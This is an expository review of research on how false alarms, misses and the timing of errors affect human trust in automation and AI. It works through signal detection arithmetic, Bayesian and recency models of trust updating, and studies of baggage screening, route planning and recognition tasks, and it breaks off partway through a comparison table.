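# How false alarms, misses and early errors affect trust in automation and AI

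## Errors, trust and the conclusions of Hoff and Bashir's review

Trust in automation is a field of research in psychology and engineering. Its researchers study how far people trust machines that do work on their behalf, and what makes that trust rise or fall. These machines include autopilots, factory controllers, baggage scanners and, in recent years, AI systems that sort images or write text. All of them sometimes make mistakes, and much of the research is about how people respond to them.

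Suppose an airport installs software that marks suspicious items in X-ray images of cabin bags. On its first morning the software flags a bag, and the screener spends two minutes opening it and finds only a hair dryer. She has almost nothing else to judge the software by, so she may open the next flagged bag a little less readily. It is unclear how much trust she will lose, or how much she should. It is also unclear whether she would have lost more if the software had missed a knife, or whether the same false alarm would have mattered in the software's sixth month, after thousands of correct calls. One of the most influential attempts to answer such questions is a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, which used about a decade of experiments to draw conclusions about which errors damage trust most.

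### Terms and measures

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and most later authors have kept that definition. Both conditions matter, because the screener would not need to trust the software if she could see inside every bag herself or if nothing depended on the result.

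Trust in this sense is an attitude, while dependence is the behaviour of following or using a system's output. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two kinds of dependence: compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is acting as if all is well when the system is silent. Many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" for every kind of dependence. There are also two kinds of error. In a false alarm, or false positive, the system reports something that is not there, as with the hair dryer it mistook for a weapon. In a miss, or false negative, it fails to report something that is there. Designers can usually make one kind of error rarer and the other more common by changing how much evidence the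 system needs before it gives an alarm.

Compliance and reliance are easy to count. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* the formulas are, in effect:

- compliance = flagged bags that the screener rejects ÷ all flagged bags
- reliance = unflagged bags that the screener passes ÷ all unflagged bags

A screener who rejects 45 of 50 flagged bags and passes 930 of 950 unflagged ones has a compliance of 90% and a reliance of about 98%. These rates measure how often she agrees with the automation, which is not quite the same as how much it influences her. She might have rejected most of those 45 bags without its help.

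Weight on advice avoids this problem. The researcher asks for a person's own estimate, shows the advice, and asks again. The weight is the distance the person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes an experiment in which Love and colleagues measured trust in an AI in a similar way, by how far people adjusted a perceptual judgement towards its suggestion. Researchers also time people's responses, but a slow reaction to an alarm may mean that the operator doubts it or is only busy.

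Researchers mostly measure the attitude of trust by asking people about it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty measures in use, sixteen of them based on self-report. The most common questionnaire with a cited source is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Scales that researchers write for a particular study are even more common, and often consist of a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?"

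Because the checklist takes a while to fill in, researchers usually hand it out after a block of trials or at the end of the session. A score from the end of a session reflects everything that happened in it, and people give that score soon after a late error but long after an early one. This could explain some of the disagreement over how the timing of errors affects trust. Kohn and colleagues describe an alternative in which people report, at frequent intervals, only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

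Different measures of trust sometimes agree. In a 2003 experiment by de Vries and colleagues, which *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) summarises, people carried out 26 route-planning tasks with the option of using an automatic planner. The researchers recorded a trust rating on a five-point scale, how often people chose the planner in the last six trials, and how much they wagered on each trial. More errors by the planner lowered all three. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study in which ratings and behaviour were strongly related and two in which they diverged, including one by Schmitt and colleagues, who named the mismatch the "trust reliance paradox". So if one experiment finds that an error lowered ratings and another finds that people kept using the aid as before, both may be right.

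### From control rooms to the review

Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with each other. Experiments followed slowly, partly because there was little automation to study. *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems* (Ingram, 2023) traces the main models of trust back to Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 recommended ways to improve what she called the calibration of trust, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. She wanted operators to be able to see how trustworthy a machine was, to know the limits of its performance, and to keep authority over which tasks it took on. She also wanted trainers to find and correct operators' false beliefs about the machine.

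In 1994 Muir also advised managers to introduce a new system carefully and limit errors early in its use, because distrust is hard to overcome once it has formed. This is a forerunner of the claim that early errors do the most damage, but Ingram presents it as design advice, not an experimental result.

Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee did their best-known experiments on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Volunteers ran the plant and could intervene in its automatic control, which sometimes failed. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), the main results of this early work were that temporary errors reduced trust even when they had no lasting effect on the system's operation, and that operators' trust was a matter of degree. Lee and Moray also considered operators' confidence in running the plant by hand, reasoning that people hand a task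 to the automation when they trust it more than themselves. An error can therefore leave an operator's behaviour unchanged if she trusts her own skill even less.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse as depending on automation when one should not, and disuse as rejecting automation that would help. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers, which reduced the benefit the machines could have brought. If the goal is calibrated trust, losing trust after an error is not bad in itself. A screener should trust the baggage software less if it flags hair dryers all day. The loss of trust is harmful when it is too large or too small for what the error reveals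 about the system.

Lee and See brought this work together. They described a loop in which people's trust in a system guides how they use it, and using it changes their trust. They also distinguished three things a person can know about a system: how it works, what its designers built it for, and how well it performs, which is what errors bear on most directly.

Ingram, following Pak and colleagues, notes that many of the early studies came from aviation and the military, where the participants were probably highly trained and belonged to organisations with their own habits of trust and teamwork. Office workers using a chatbot may react differently to its errors.

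### What Hoff and Bashir reviewed

Hoff and Bashir first presented their ideas in a six-page conference paper, *A theoretical model for trust in automated systems* (2013), and published the full review in the journal *Human Factors* two years later. They searched for research from January 2002 to June 2013 and kept only papers that reported an experiment in which people worked with an automated system to achieve a goal. The experimenters also had to have measured how trust, or a behaviour connected with trust, related to some other variable. That left 101 papers containing 127 studies.

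The review's inclusion rule covers studies of behaviour as well as attitudes, so a conclusion about "trust" may rest partly on experiments that measured dependence. The rule excludes user surveys of any size and records from systems in daily use.

Hoff and Bashir sorted the causes of variation in trust into three layers:

- *Dispositional trust* is what a person brings to any machine, from culture, age and personality.
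- *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, which include the difficulty of the task and the operator's workload, but also mood, attention and self-confidence.
- *Learned trust* comes from knowledge of systems. Part of it is there before first use, from reputation and from experience with similar machines (initial learned trust), and part forms during use (dynamic learned trust).

Errors lower dynamic learned trust, but the other layers set the level it falls from. Hoff and Bashir held that disposition matters most before a person has any experience of the system. *Do you still trust me?*, by Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, illustrates how trust can change with experience. Forty-nine students lent money over six rounds to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who repaid as promised for three rounds and then fell short. Trust ratings rose by about 0.27 points a round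 while the partner kept its word and dropped by 1.06 at the first broken promise, roughly four rounds' worth of gain. The students' general disposition to trust predicted some of the change. The sample is small and a broken promise is not a detection error, but this pattern of slow gain and rapid loss is why researchers care about individual errors.

### What the review concluded about errors

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system performs correctly. Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, introduces the review's findings by calling it the most critical aspect of a system's performance for trust, and cites a 2008 X-ray screening study by Merritt and Ilgen. Ingram also describes a consensus that people trust a technology much less once they have seen it make mistakes, and lists studies and reviews from 2004 to 2019 that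 agree.

The finer claims concern which mistakes. In Quinn's account each of them comes with a single study:

- Severe failures harm trust more than minor ones (Muir and Moray, 1996).
- Failures early in a person's use of a system may do more damage than later ones (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).
- Failures on tasks that look easy to the user may do more damage (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006).
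- The type of failure may matter, and in a military task misses hurt trust more than false alarms (Davenport and Bustamante, 2010).

This is little evidence for conclusions that later authors often repeat. Quinn was writing a thesis introduction, not checking the review's evidence, so Hoff and Bashir may have had somewhat more support for each claim. But *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), which credits the review with the same list of factors, cites only two studies for timing and difficulty together. Muir and Moray's experiments predate the search period by more than five years, so they cannot be among the 127. The claim about reliability rests on a large body of work, while the claims about timing, difficulty and type rested on a handful of experiments at most.

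The claim has also become stronger as it was repeated. Quinn writes that early failures "may" be more damaging, but *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* states without qualification that early errors have a greater negative impact.

Belief in the timing effect influences how researchers design experiments. In Quinn's own study, participants picked taxi fares with the help of software that failed in 40 of every 200 trials. Quinn allowed no failures before the tenth trial so that trust could build first. This was sensible for a study of apologies, but it means the experiment cannot show how an error on the first trial would have affected trust.

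Hoff and Bashir did not rank false alarms above misses or the reverse. Quinn takes from them the explanation that the difference may come from the consequences of each error, which would allow for the conflicting results that studies have found. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), experiments by Dixon, Wickens, McCarley and others often found false alarms more harmful than misses, to both performance and trust. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that this holds on a railway, where a false alarm might only make a train brake and run late, while a miss can mean that the train hits someone.

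### False alarms and misses in systems that write text

Hoff and Bashir's evidence predates the spread of AI systems that write. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" suit a machine whose one job is to report whether something is there. Some uses of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fit these terms exactly. If a lawyer asks a model to mark the risky clauses in a contract, marking a harmless clause is a false alarm and leaving a risky one unmarked is a miss.

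Ordinary writing has only loose counterparts to false alarms and misses. A false statement resembles a false alarm because the system has asserted something untrue. A needless warning, such as advice to see a doctor about a paper cut, is a closer match because it warns of a danger that isn't there. An omission resembles a miss, such as a summary of a drug's side effects that leaves out the dangerous one.

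An alarm is a single yes or no, whereas a page of text holds dozens of claims and can leave out true ones while including false ones. Detection systems can also make both kinds of error at once. The train study cites work by Müller and colleagues (2024) on an AI that looked for faults. In that work, when the AI missed the real fault and also highlighted a sound area, the harm was greater than the sum of the harms from each error alone. If the same is true of text, an answer that replaces the right fact with a wrong one could be worse than a count of its errors would suggest.

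Reliance, or trusting a system when it flags nothing, is harder to measure when the system writes text. The bags that the baggage software leaves unflagged can be counted, so a rate of reliance can be calculated. A text leaves out nearly everything, and whether a particular omission is a miss depends on what the reader needed to know, so there is no total of correct omissions to divide by. Compliance is a little easier to measure, since one can at least ask which of the system's statements a reader accepted.

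The screener can tell whether the alarm was false as soon as she opens the bag, but someone who reads a plausible false sentence discovers the error only if she checks, and she may already have used the sentence by then. *Fluency Over Adequacy* describes a face-recognition experiment in which people's trust fell much further when they had accepted the system's wrong suggestion than when they had rejected it, although the system's error was the same in both cases. By that logic, a false statement that a reader has already passed on to a client should reduce her trust more than one she caught on the first reading.

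Which kind of error does more harm also depends on the task, whereas on a railway it is roughly fixed. An invented precedent in a legal brief can do more harm than a missing one, while in a list of drug interactions an omission is usually worse.

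## What theory predicts about error type and timing

Hoff and Bashir's conclusions about the type and timing of errors rest on a handful of experiments, so it helps to know what theory predicts before looking at the data. Predictions about error type come from signal detection theory, which engineers devised for radar and psychologists adopted in the 1950s. It describes how a detector trades misses for false alarms, and how informative each alarm is as a result. Predictions about timing depend on how people learn, particularly how much one more success or failure should change their estimate of a machine's reliability.

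### Why most alarms can be false

The baggage software gives each bag a score for how much it looks like a threat. Bags with weapons usually score higher than bags without, but the two groups overlap, and a hair dryer can outscore a knife seen edge-on. The designer picks a threshold, and the software flags every bag that scores above it. The hit rate is the share of real threats that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags. A lower threshold raises both. The software's sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. A better algorithm increases sensitivity, whereas moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, or the reverse.

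Suppose the software screens 10,000 bags, and 100 of them contain a weapon, a base rate of 1%. It flags 95% of the weapons and 5% of the harmless bags. That produces 95 true alarms, 5 misses and 495 false alarms (5% of the 9,900 harmless bags). Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value is 16%. The software's silences are far more reliable than its alarms, because 9,405 of the 9,410 bags it doesn't flag are harmless, a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

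This is a good detector. Its alarm multiplies the odds of a weapon by 19 (95% divided by 5%), which raises the chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6. Most alarms are still false because weapons are so rare.

The designer could raise the threshold until only 1% of harmless bags trigger an alarm. If sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 3.3, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread), the hit rate drops to about 83%. The system then produces 83 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 46% of alarms are true, but it misses 17 weapons instead of 5.

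The situation is very different when half of all cases contain a target, as they often do in laboratories. For example, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler put a target in half of their trials in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*.

| Cases with a threat | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% | 99.9% |
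| 1% | 83% | 1% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 83% | 1% | 99% | 86% |

At the airport, raising the threshold nearly triples the share of alarms that are true and has almost no effect on how reliably the absence of an alarm means there is no threat. In the laboratory, the same change barely improves the alarms and makes the absence of an alarm noticeably less reliable. A volunteer and a screener could therefore use identical software and form opposite views on whether false alarms or misses are the problem.

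Detectors with similar overall reliability can differ widely in how often their alarms are correct. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) asked 130 people to look for threats in photographs from simulated drones with the help of an automated detector. In all five groups of participants, the detector caught 80% of threats and gave a false alarm in 40% of safe trials. Only the base rate of threats differed between groups, from 10% to 50%, and the detector's overall reliability rose with it from 62% to 70%. But 18% of alarms were correct in the group with the lowest base rate (8 of 44), compared with 67% in the group with the highest (40 of 60), while the share of silences that were correct fell from 96% to 75%.

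Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that designers usually choose a low alert threshold because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe also cite an analysis of air traffic control in which well over half of aircraft conflict warnings may be false. So operators outside the laboratory often see many false alarms and few misses, however good the algorithm is.

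### Meyer's prediction

Joachim Meyer first suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance after an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he then analysed how a rational person should respond to warnings. As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise the result, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. When the software flags a bag, the screener needs to know how often its alarms are right, not how often it is right when it stays silent.

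Both kinds of error affect both predictive values, so researchers simplify slightly when they say, as they often do, that false alarms lower only compliance and misses lower only reliance. If the baggage software missed 17 weapons instead of 5 and still gave 495 false alarms, the share of true alarms would fall from 16% to 14%, but a screener would need to open thousands of flagged bags to notice.

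More importantly, rational compliance need not fall whenever the positive predictive value does. If letting a weapon through is 99 times as bad as searching a bag for nothing, the screener should search whenever the chance of a weapon is above 1%. She should therefore open every flagged bag whether 16% or 46% of alarms are true. False alarms give her a reason to stop only if they lower the positive predictive value below that 1% threshold, or if she doesn't have time to open every flagged bag.

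In the cry-wolf effect, people respond more slowly or less often after experiencing false alarms. Whether that is a mistake depends on the consequences. Responding slowly may even be sensible. Wickens and Colcombe point out that predictions of aircraft conflicts become more reliable as the aircraft get closer, so they expected pilots who hesitate to judge conflicts more accurately.

They also considered what happens when the operator has another job to do, as pilots always do. A low threshold produces few misses, so the pilot can stop checking the traffic display when no alarm is sounding and attend to flying. But it also produces more alarms, each of which interrupts the flying. Because these effects oppose each other, theory alone cannot settle whether misses or false alarms do more harm to the operator's other work, and Wickens and Colcombe note that earlier experiments had given ambiguous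 results.

Meyer's prediction assumes that people judge alarms and silences separately. They might instead form a single opinion of the machine, in which case any error would lower both compliance and reliance. Experiments have mostly found something in between, with false alarms reducing reliance as well as compliance. Wiczorek and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. False alarms may be easier to notice than misses, or people may be so afraid of missing something that any doubt about the machine makes them go back to checking for themselves.

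Wiczorek and colleagues separate the machine's influence on a person from mere agreement with it. They treat the person as a detector too, with a threshold for reporting a threat, and first estimate that threshold without any aid. They then measure compliance as how far an alarm lowers the threshold, and reliance as how far an all-clear raises it. A person who ignores the machine scores zero on both.

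### One failure in twenty trials

Signal detection theory does not model learning, so it does not predict whether an early error should reduce trust more than a late one. For example, a woman starts out expecting a machine to be right 80% of the time. She uses it 20 times and sees it fail once, on either the first or the last trial. Her final estimate of its accuracy depends on how she learns.

Suppose first that she updates by Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine existing beliefs with new evidence. Her starting belief is a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over every possible reliability from 0 to 1. Two numbers set its shape, and they can be read as counts of imagined past successes and failures. With Beta(8,2), she acts as if she had already seen 8 successes and 2 failures, so she expects a reliability of 8/10. Each real success adds one to the first number, and each real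 failure adds one to the second.

A failure on trial 1 lowers her estimate to 8/11, or 0.73, and 19 successes then raise it to 27/30, or 0.90. If the failure comes on trial 20 instead, her estimate first climbs to 27/29, or 0.93, and then falls to 27/30. The early failure moves her estimate by 7 points and the late one by 3, because she has more evidence by trial 20. She ends at 0.90 either way, since the final estimate depends only on how many successes and failures she has seen.

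Now suppose she gives more weight to recent events. After each trial she moves her estimate 20% of the way towards the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the failure comes on trial 1, her estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.64, but each later success closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1, and she finishes at 0.99. If the failure comes last, her estimate rises almost to 1 and then drops to 0.80, so the late error leaves her with a much lower final estimate than the early one.

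Finally, suppose she updates by Bayes' rule but stops using the machine if her estimate falls below 0.75. A failure on trial 1 lowers her estimate to 0.73, so she quits. Her estimate then stays at 0.73 because she never sees the 19 successes that would have raised it. If the failure comes on trial 20 instead, she ends at 0.90 and never comes close to quitting.

| How she learns | Final estimate, failure on trial 1 | Final estimate, failure on trial 20 |
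|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recency weighting | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Bayes' rule, quits below 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

So reasonable-looking assumptions about learning can produce any answer about early errors. The result for the user who quits is also quite fragile. One success before the failure is enough to keep her using the machine, because a failure on trial 2 leaves her at exactly 0.75. A stricter user who quits below 0.80 would give up after a failure on any of the first four trials. How much early errors matter therefore depends on how firm a person's first expectations are and how easily they can do without the machine.

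The choice of measure can also determine which failure looks worse. Suppose a researcher asks for a rating after every trial and averages all 20. The Bayesian who never quits averages 0.84 with the early failure and 0.89 with the late one, while the recency weighter averages 0.91 and 0.95. The early failure looks worse for both because the session ends before a late failure can lower any later ratings. This is true even though the early failure barely affects the recency weighter's rating by the end. A researcher who asks only once, at the end, would find no difference for the Bayesian and a much lower rating after the late failure for the recency weighter.

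### Published accounts of how people learn from errors

Researchers have proposed versions of all three kinds of learning. Guo and Yang's model, from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), represents trust as a Beta distribution. Unlike the plain Bayesian calculation, it can give successes and failures different weights. The model fits three regularities from earlier experiments: trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before, failures change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises with repeated use. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) uses the same model and describes alternatives, including OPTIMo, which treats trust as hidden and estimates it from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour.

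The Beta model predicts that the final level of trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order. Suppose that a failure counts three times as much as a success, and that a user sees one failure in 20 trials. A failure on trial 1 lowers her trust from 0.80 to 0.62, and a failure on trial 20 lowers it from 0.93 to 0.84. In both cases, her trust is 0.84 after trial 20. Weighting failures more heavily makes each loss larger but doesn't change this result. If early errors permanently lower trust more than later ones do among people who keep using a machine, the model is missing something.

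Earlier work on trust in automation also gave recent events more weight. After the pasteurisation experiments of 1992, Lee and Moray modelled trust after each run as a function of trust after the previous run, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred, so the influence of an old fault fades as new runs come in. Also in 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn argued that the order of evidence can lead people to give more weight to either the earliest or the latest items. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, cite more recent work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the latest outcome the most weight.

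In 1999 the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled why first impressions might last. In their model, a person weighs two hypotheses and sometimes misreads evidence against the one she currently favours as evidence for it. If she misreads often enough, she can become almost certain of the wrong hypothesis however much evidence she sees. This confirmatory bias might seem to make early errors more harmful.

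For a user who starts out trusting the machine, though, confirmatory bias softens the effect of an early error. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) model a person who discounts any failure she sees if she expects the machine to be right more often than not. At the strongest setting, a failure counts as half a failure and half a success. After a failure on trial 1, the user who starts from Beta(8,2) would then lower her estimate of the machine's accuracy only to 0.77, and she would not quit. Confirmatory bias makes an early error worse for people who begin undecided or sceptical, because the error can decide which hypothesis they favour.

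The user who quits is an example of what Jerker Denrell and James March called the hot stove effect in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, hot or cold. Someone who overrates a machine keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it stops using it and so gets no evidence that would correct her.

This mechanism only works if people have to use the machine to see how it performs. For example, a person who abandons a chatbot after a bad first answer doesn't find out how well it would have done afterward. But most experiments that track trust from trial to trial show participants how the machine performs whether or not they use it. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer and the correct answer after every trial, even when the participants had chosen to answer for themselves.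 Chung and Yang also told everyone after each trial whether the detector had been right. Showing everyone the same evidence is a sensible way to study how beliefs change, but it removes the mechanism that gives the strongest reason to worry about early errors.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so errors stand out and trust falls sharply. For a Bayesian, high expectations alone do not produce a sharp fall. Someone who starts from Beta(99,1) expects 99% reliability and still expects 98% after a failure, because her prior has the weight of 100 observations. The expectation has to be closer to all or nothing. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a machine never errs, and thinks that otherwise it is right 60% of the time. Her initial estimate of its reliability is 0.96. A single failure rules out the possibility that the machine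 is flawless, so her estimate drops to 0.60 and stays there. That would explain why people lose so much trust over one error, but not why the timing of the error would matter, since she ends at 0.60 whether the failure comes first or last.

People may also no longer expect automation to be perfect. Chung and Yang gave participants a questionnaire on this belief before the experiment, and group averages for high expectations ranged from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5. The participants were 23 years old on average and had presumably seen software fail many times. Those whose trust stayed lowest throughout had started with the lowest expectations, so disappointment does not explain their distrust well.

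### How trust changes from one trial to the next

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust often enough to compare such models with what people do. Seventy-five adults looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 recognition trials. In each trial, they chose between two pictures from memory, saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

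Trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct one, so one error cancelled the trust gained from nearly three correct recommendations. Yang and colleagues see this as support for a negativity bias, consistent with earlier studies in which failures were much rarer.

It is not clear that this asymmetry is a bias. The user with the Beta(8,2) belief loses 7.3 points after a first failure and gains only 1.8 after a first success, although she gives them equal weight. Any Bayesian who expects a machine to be right most of the time will be more surprised by a failure than by a success, and will change her estimate more. Someone who expects 75% reliability should change it three times as much. Average trust at the end of the experiment was between 57 and 82, so a ratio of nearly three is about what one would expect if the ratings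 are read as probabilities. That reading is doubtful, because a trust rating is not an estimate of reliability. Even so, slow gains and quick losses do not by themselves show that people overreact to errors. The same caution applies to the lending experiment in which one broken promise undid about four rounds of gain.

Other results are harder to explain by simply counting successes and failures. When participants chose the right picture from memory and then received wrong advice, they lost 5.0 points of trust on average if they switched to the wrong answer and 3.7 if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was wrong in both cases and only the result differed. This fits the face-recognition experiment, in which trust fell further when people had accepted a wrong suggestion. However, people who followed the advice may have trusted the aid more at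 that moment, and so had more trust to lose.

Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, in which a participant's own performance affected how she judged the aid. Correct advice raised her rating of the aid by 1.9 points when she had first chosen wrongly and then followed the advice, but by only 1.2 when she had already been right. Wrong advice that ended in a wrong answer lowered the rating by 5.0 points if she had been right at first and by 4.2 if she had been wrong, though this second difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). They treat the contrast effect as irrational. I am less sure, because a participant's own success may be a sign that the picture was easy, and an aid that fails on easy pictures may well be worse.

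The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on the size of these individual changes, but it did affect final trust, which averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time and 82 for the one that was right 90% of the time. The less reliable aid made 12 errors instead of 4, so the losses in trust added up to more. Yang and colleagues averaged the changes over all 40 trials, so their figures cannot show whether an error on trial 3 reduced trust more than one on trial 33.

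### Differences between people

An average can also hide quite different reactions. Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model separately to each of their 130 participants, who rated their trust in the threat detector after each of 100 trials. They grouped people by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it. Ninety-one were "Bayesian decision makers", with fairly high trust that changed much as the model predicted. Twenty-five were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. Earlier studies, including *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), had found the same three types with more reliable machines. Chung and Yang found them also at reliabilities of 62% to 70%, around and below the level at which an aid usually stops being useful.

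The model's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 for the Bayesian decision makers and the disbelievers, and 0.24 for the oscillators. This is a good fit for nine people in ten, but it is less impressive because Chung and Yang updated each person's parameters after every trial, using that person's ratings so far, and trust seldom changes much from one trial to the next. They also used the size of the error to define the groups, so the model was bound to fit the oscillators badly. The label "Bayesian" is also loose, because the model can give each person's successes and failures whatever weights suit the data.

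In the fitted model, the average Bayesian decision maker began with a positive count of about 232 and a negative count of about 128, and each trial added only about 2. The starting belief was therefore equivalent to about 180 trials of experience, compared with 10 in the Beta(8,2) example. A failure on the first trial would lower such a person's trust by about a third of a point out of 100. A few people with nearly constant ratings may have inflated these averages, but the comparison still shows how much the predicted damage from an early error depends on the strength of the starting belief.

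For disbelievers, the average weight of a failure was 15 times that of a success. They followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers. Their extra checking did not give them significantly better detection scores, and they did worse on the steering task they performed at the same time.

Chung and Yang found differences between the groups on seven of the 28 personal characteristics they measured, and used these to predict a person's type with 70% accuracy. But 70% of their participants were Bayesian decision makers, so giving everyone that label would be about as accurate. The link between being a disbeliever and expecting less of the machine looks better supported, because Bhat and colleagues found it too. They also found disbelievers less agreeable, which Chung and Yang did not.

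### When ratings do not move at all

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues allows a more direct comparison with Bayes' rule. They asked 240 American adults to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, with ten trials of each. A simulated AI was right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. After each trial, participants estimated the chance that the AI would be right on the next one.

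How far a Bayesian should revise her belief depends on how firm it was to begin with. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked people before each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. Someone with a Beta(8,2) belief would say 82% and 73%, and the gap between these answers implies that her belief carries the weight of ten trials. Someone with a firmer belief would give answers closer together.

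On average, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They also carried their opinions from one task to the next. If a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, her first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict, since poor grammar checking is at least weak evidence about the AI's other abilities. This carry-over makes it harder to define an early error. An error on the first travel question is early in that task, but it may come after ten grammar trials that have shaped the user's view of the AI.

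When the same researchers reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate*, they found that 67% of the estimates had not changed from the previous trial. Among those that did change, the average response was about 95% of the Bayesian step. The earlier figure of one half therefore combined many unchanged ratings with a smaller number that moved about as far as they should. The 95% does not prove that people are good Bayesians underneath, because it excludes every trial on which they left their estimates unchanged. An unchanged rating also does not prove that a person learned nothing, since she may have changed her mind by two points and not bothered to move the slider.

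People were more likely to change their ratings when the outcome was further from what they expected. They also changed them a little more often at the start, in about 37% of the first three trials and 29% to 33% of later ones. This could be because early evidence counts for more, but people may also have grown tired of answering the same question.

Biswas and colleagues then compared formal models of learning on 656 sequences of ten ratings. In the main comparison, a model with no change fitted best in 36% of sequences, followed by one that weights good and bad news differently, with 26%. Confirmatory bias fitted best in 5%, simple recency weighting in 4%, and the plain Bayesian model in less than 1%. Their method favours simple models, which helps the no-change model. To test how reliable these classifications were, they simulated ratings from known models and tried to identify which model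 had produced them. They correctly identified the no-change model 60% of the time and the good-and-bad-news model 40% of the time, but several others only 4% to 16% of the time, so ten ratings are too few to tell most of these models apart.

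## Experiments that compare false alarms with misses

Whether false alarms or misses do more harm depends on the operator's other tasks and on how she judges the machine. Theory does not settle the question, so researchers have built some aids that mostly give false alarms and others that mostly miss events, and compared the people who use them. Most of these experiments measure behaviour, such as how quickly someone responds to an alarm, and only some also include questions about trust.

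### The experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley

Later papers often cite one small experiment as evidence that false alarms are worse than misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) first described it in a technical report, and the journal *Human Factors* published it in 2007. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to track a moving target. They also had to check a gauge below the target against a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. A reading outside that range meant the system had failed, and they had to press a key. The system failed in half of the 30-second trials. The students completed 20 practice trials and then 80 test trials, and the screen flashed green or red after each one to show whether their answer was right.

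One group worked without help, and another had an aid that spoke a warning at every failure and never otherwise. The other two groups each had an aid that was right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true in 40 of 72 cases (56%), and its silences were always correct. The miss-prone aid's alarms were always true, and its silences were correct in 40 of 72 cases. Each aid therefore gave certain information in 8 trials and almost none in the other 72, because failures occurred in half of all trials. If people judged alarms and silences separately, as they should under Meyer's theory, the group with the false-alarm-prone aid would check the gauge at every alarm but not during silence. The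 group with the miss-prone aid would respond to alarms at once and watch the gauge the rest of the time.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
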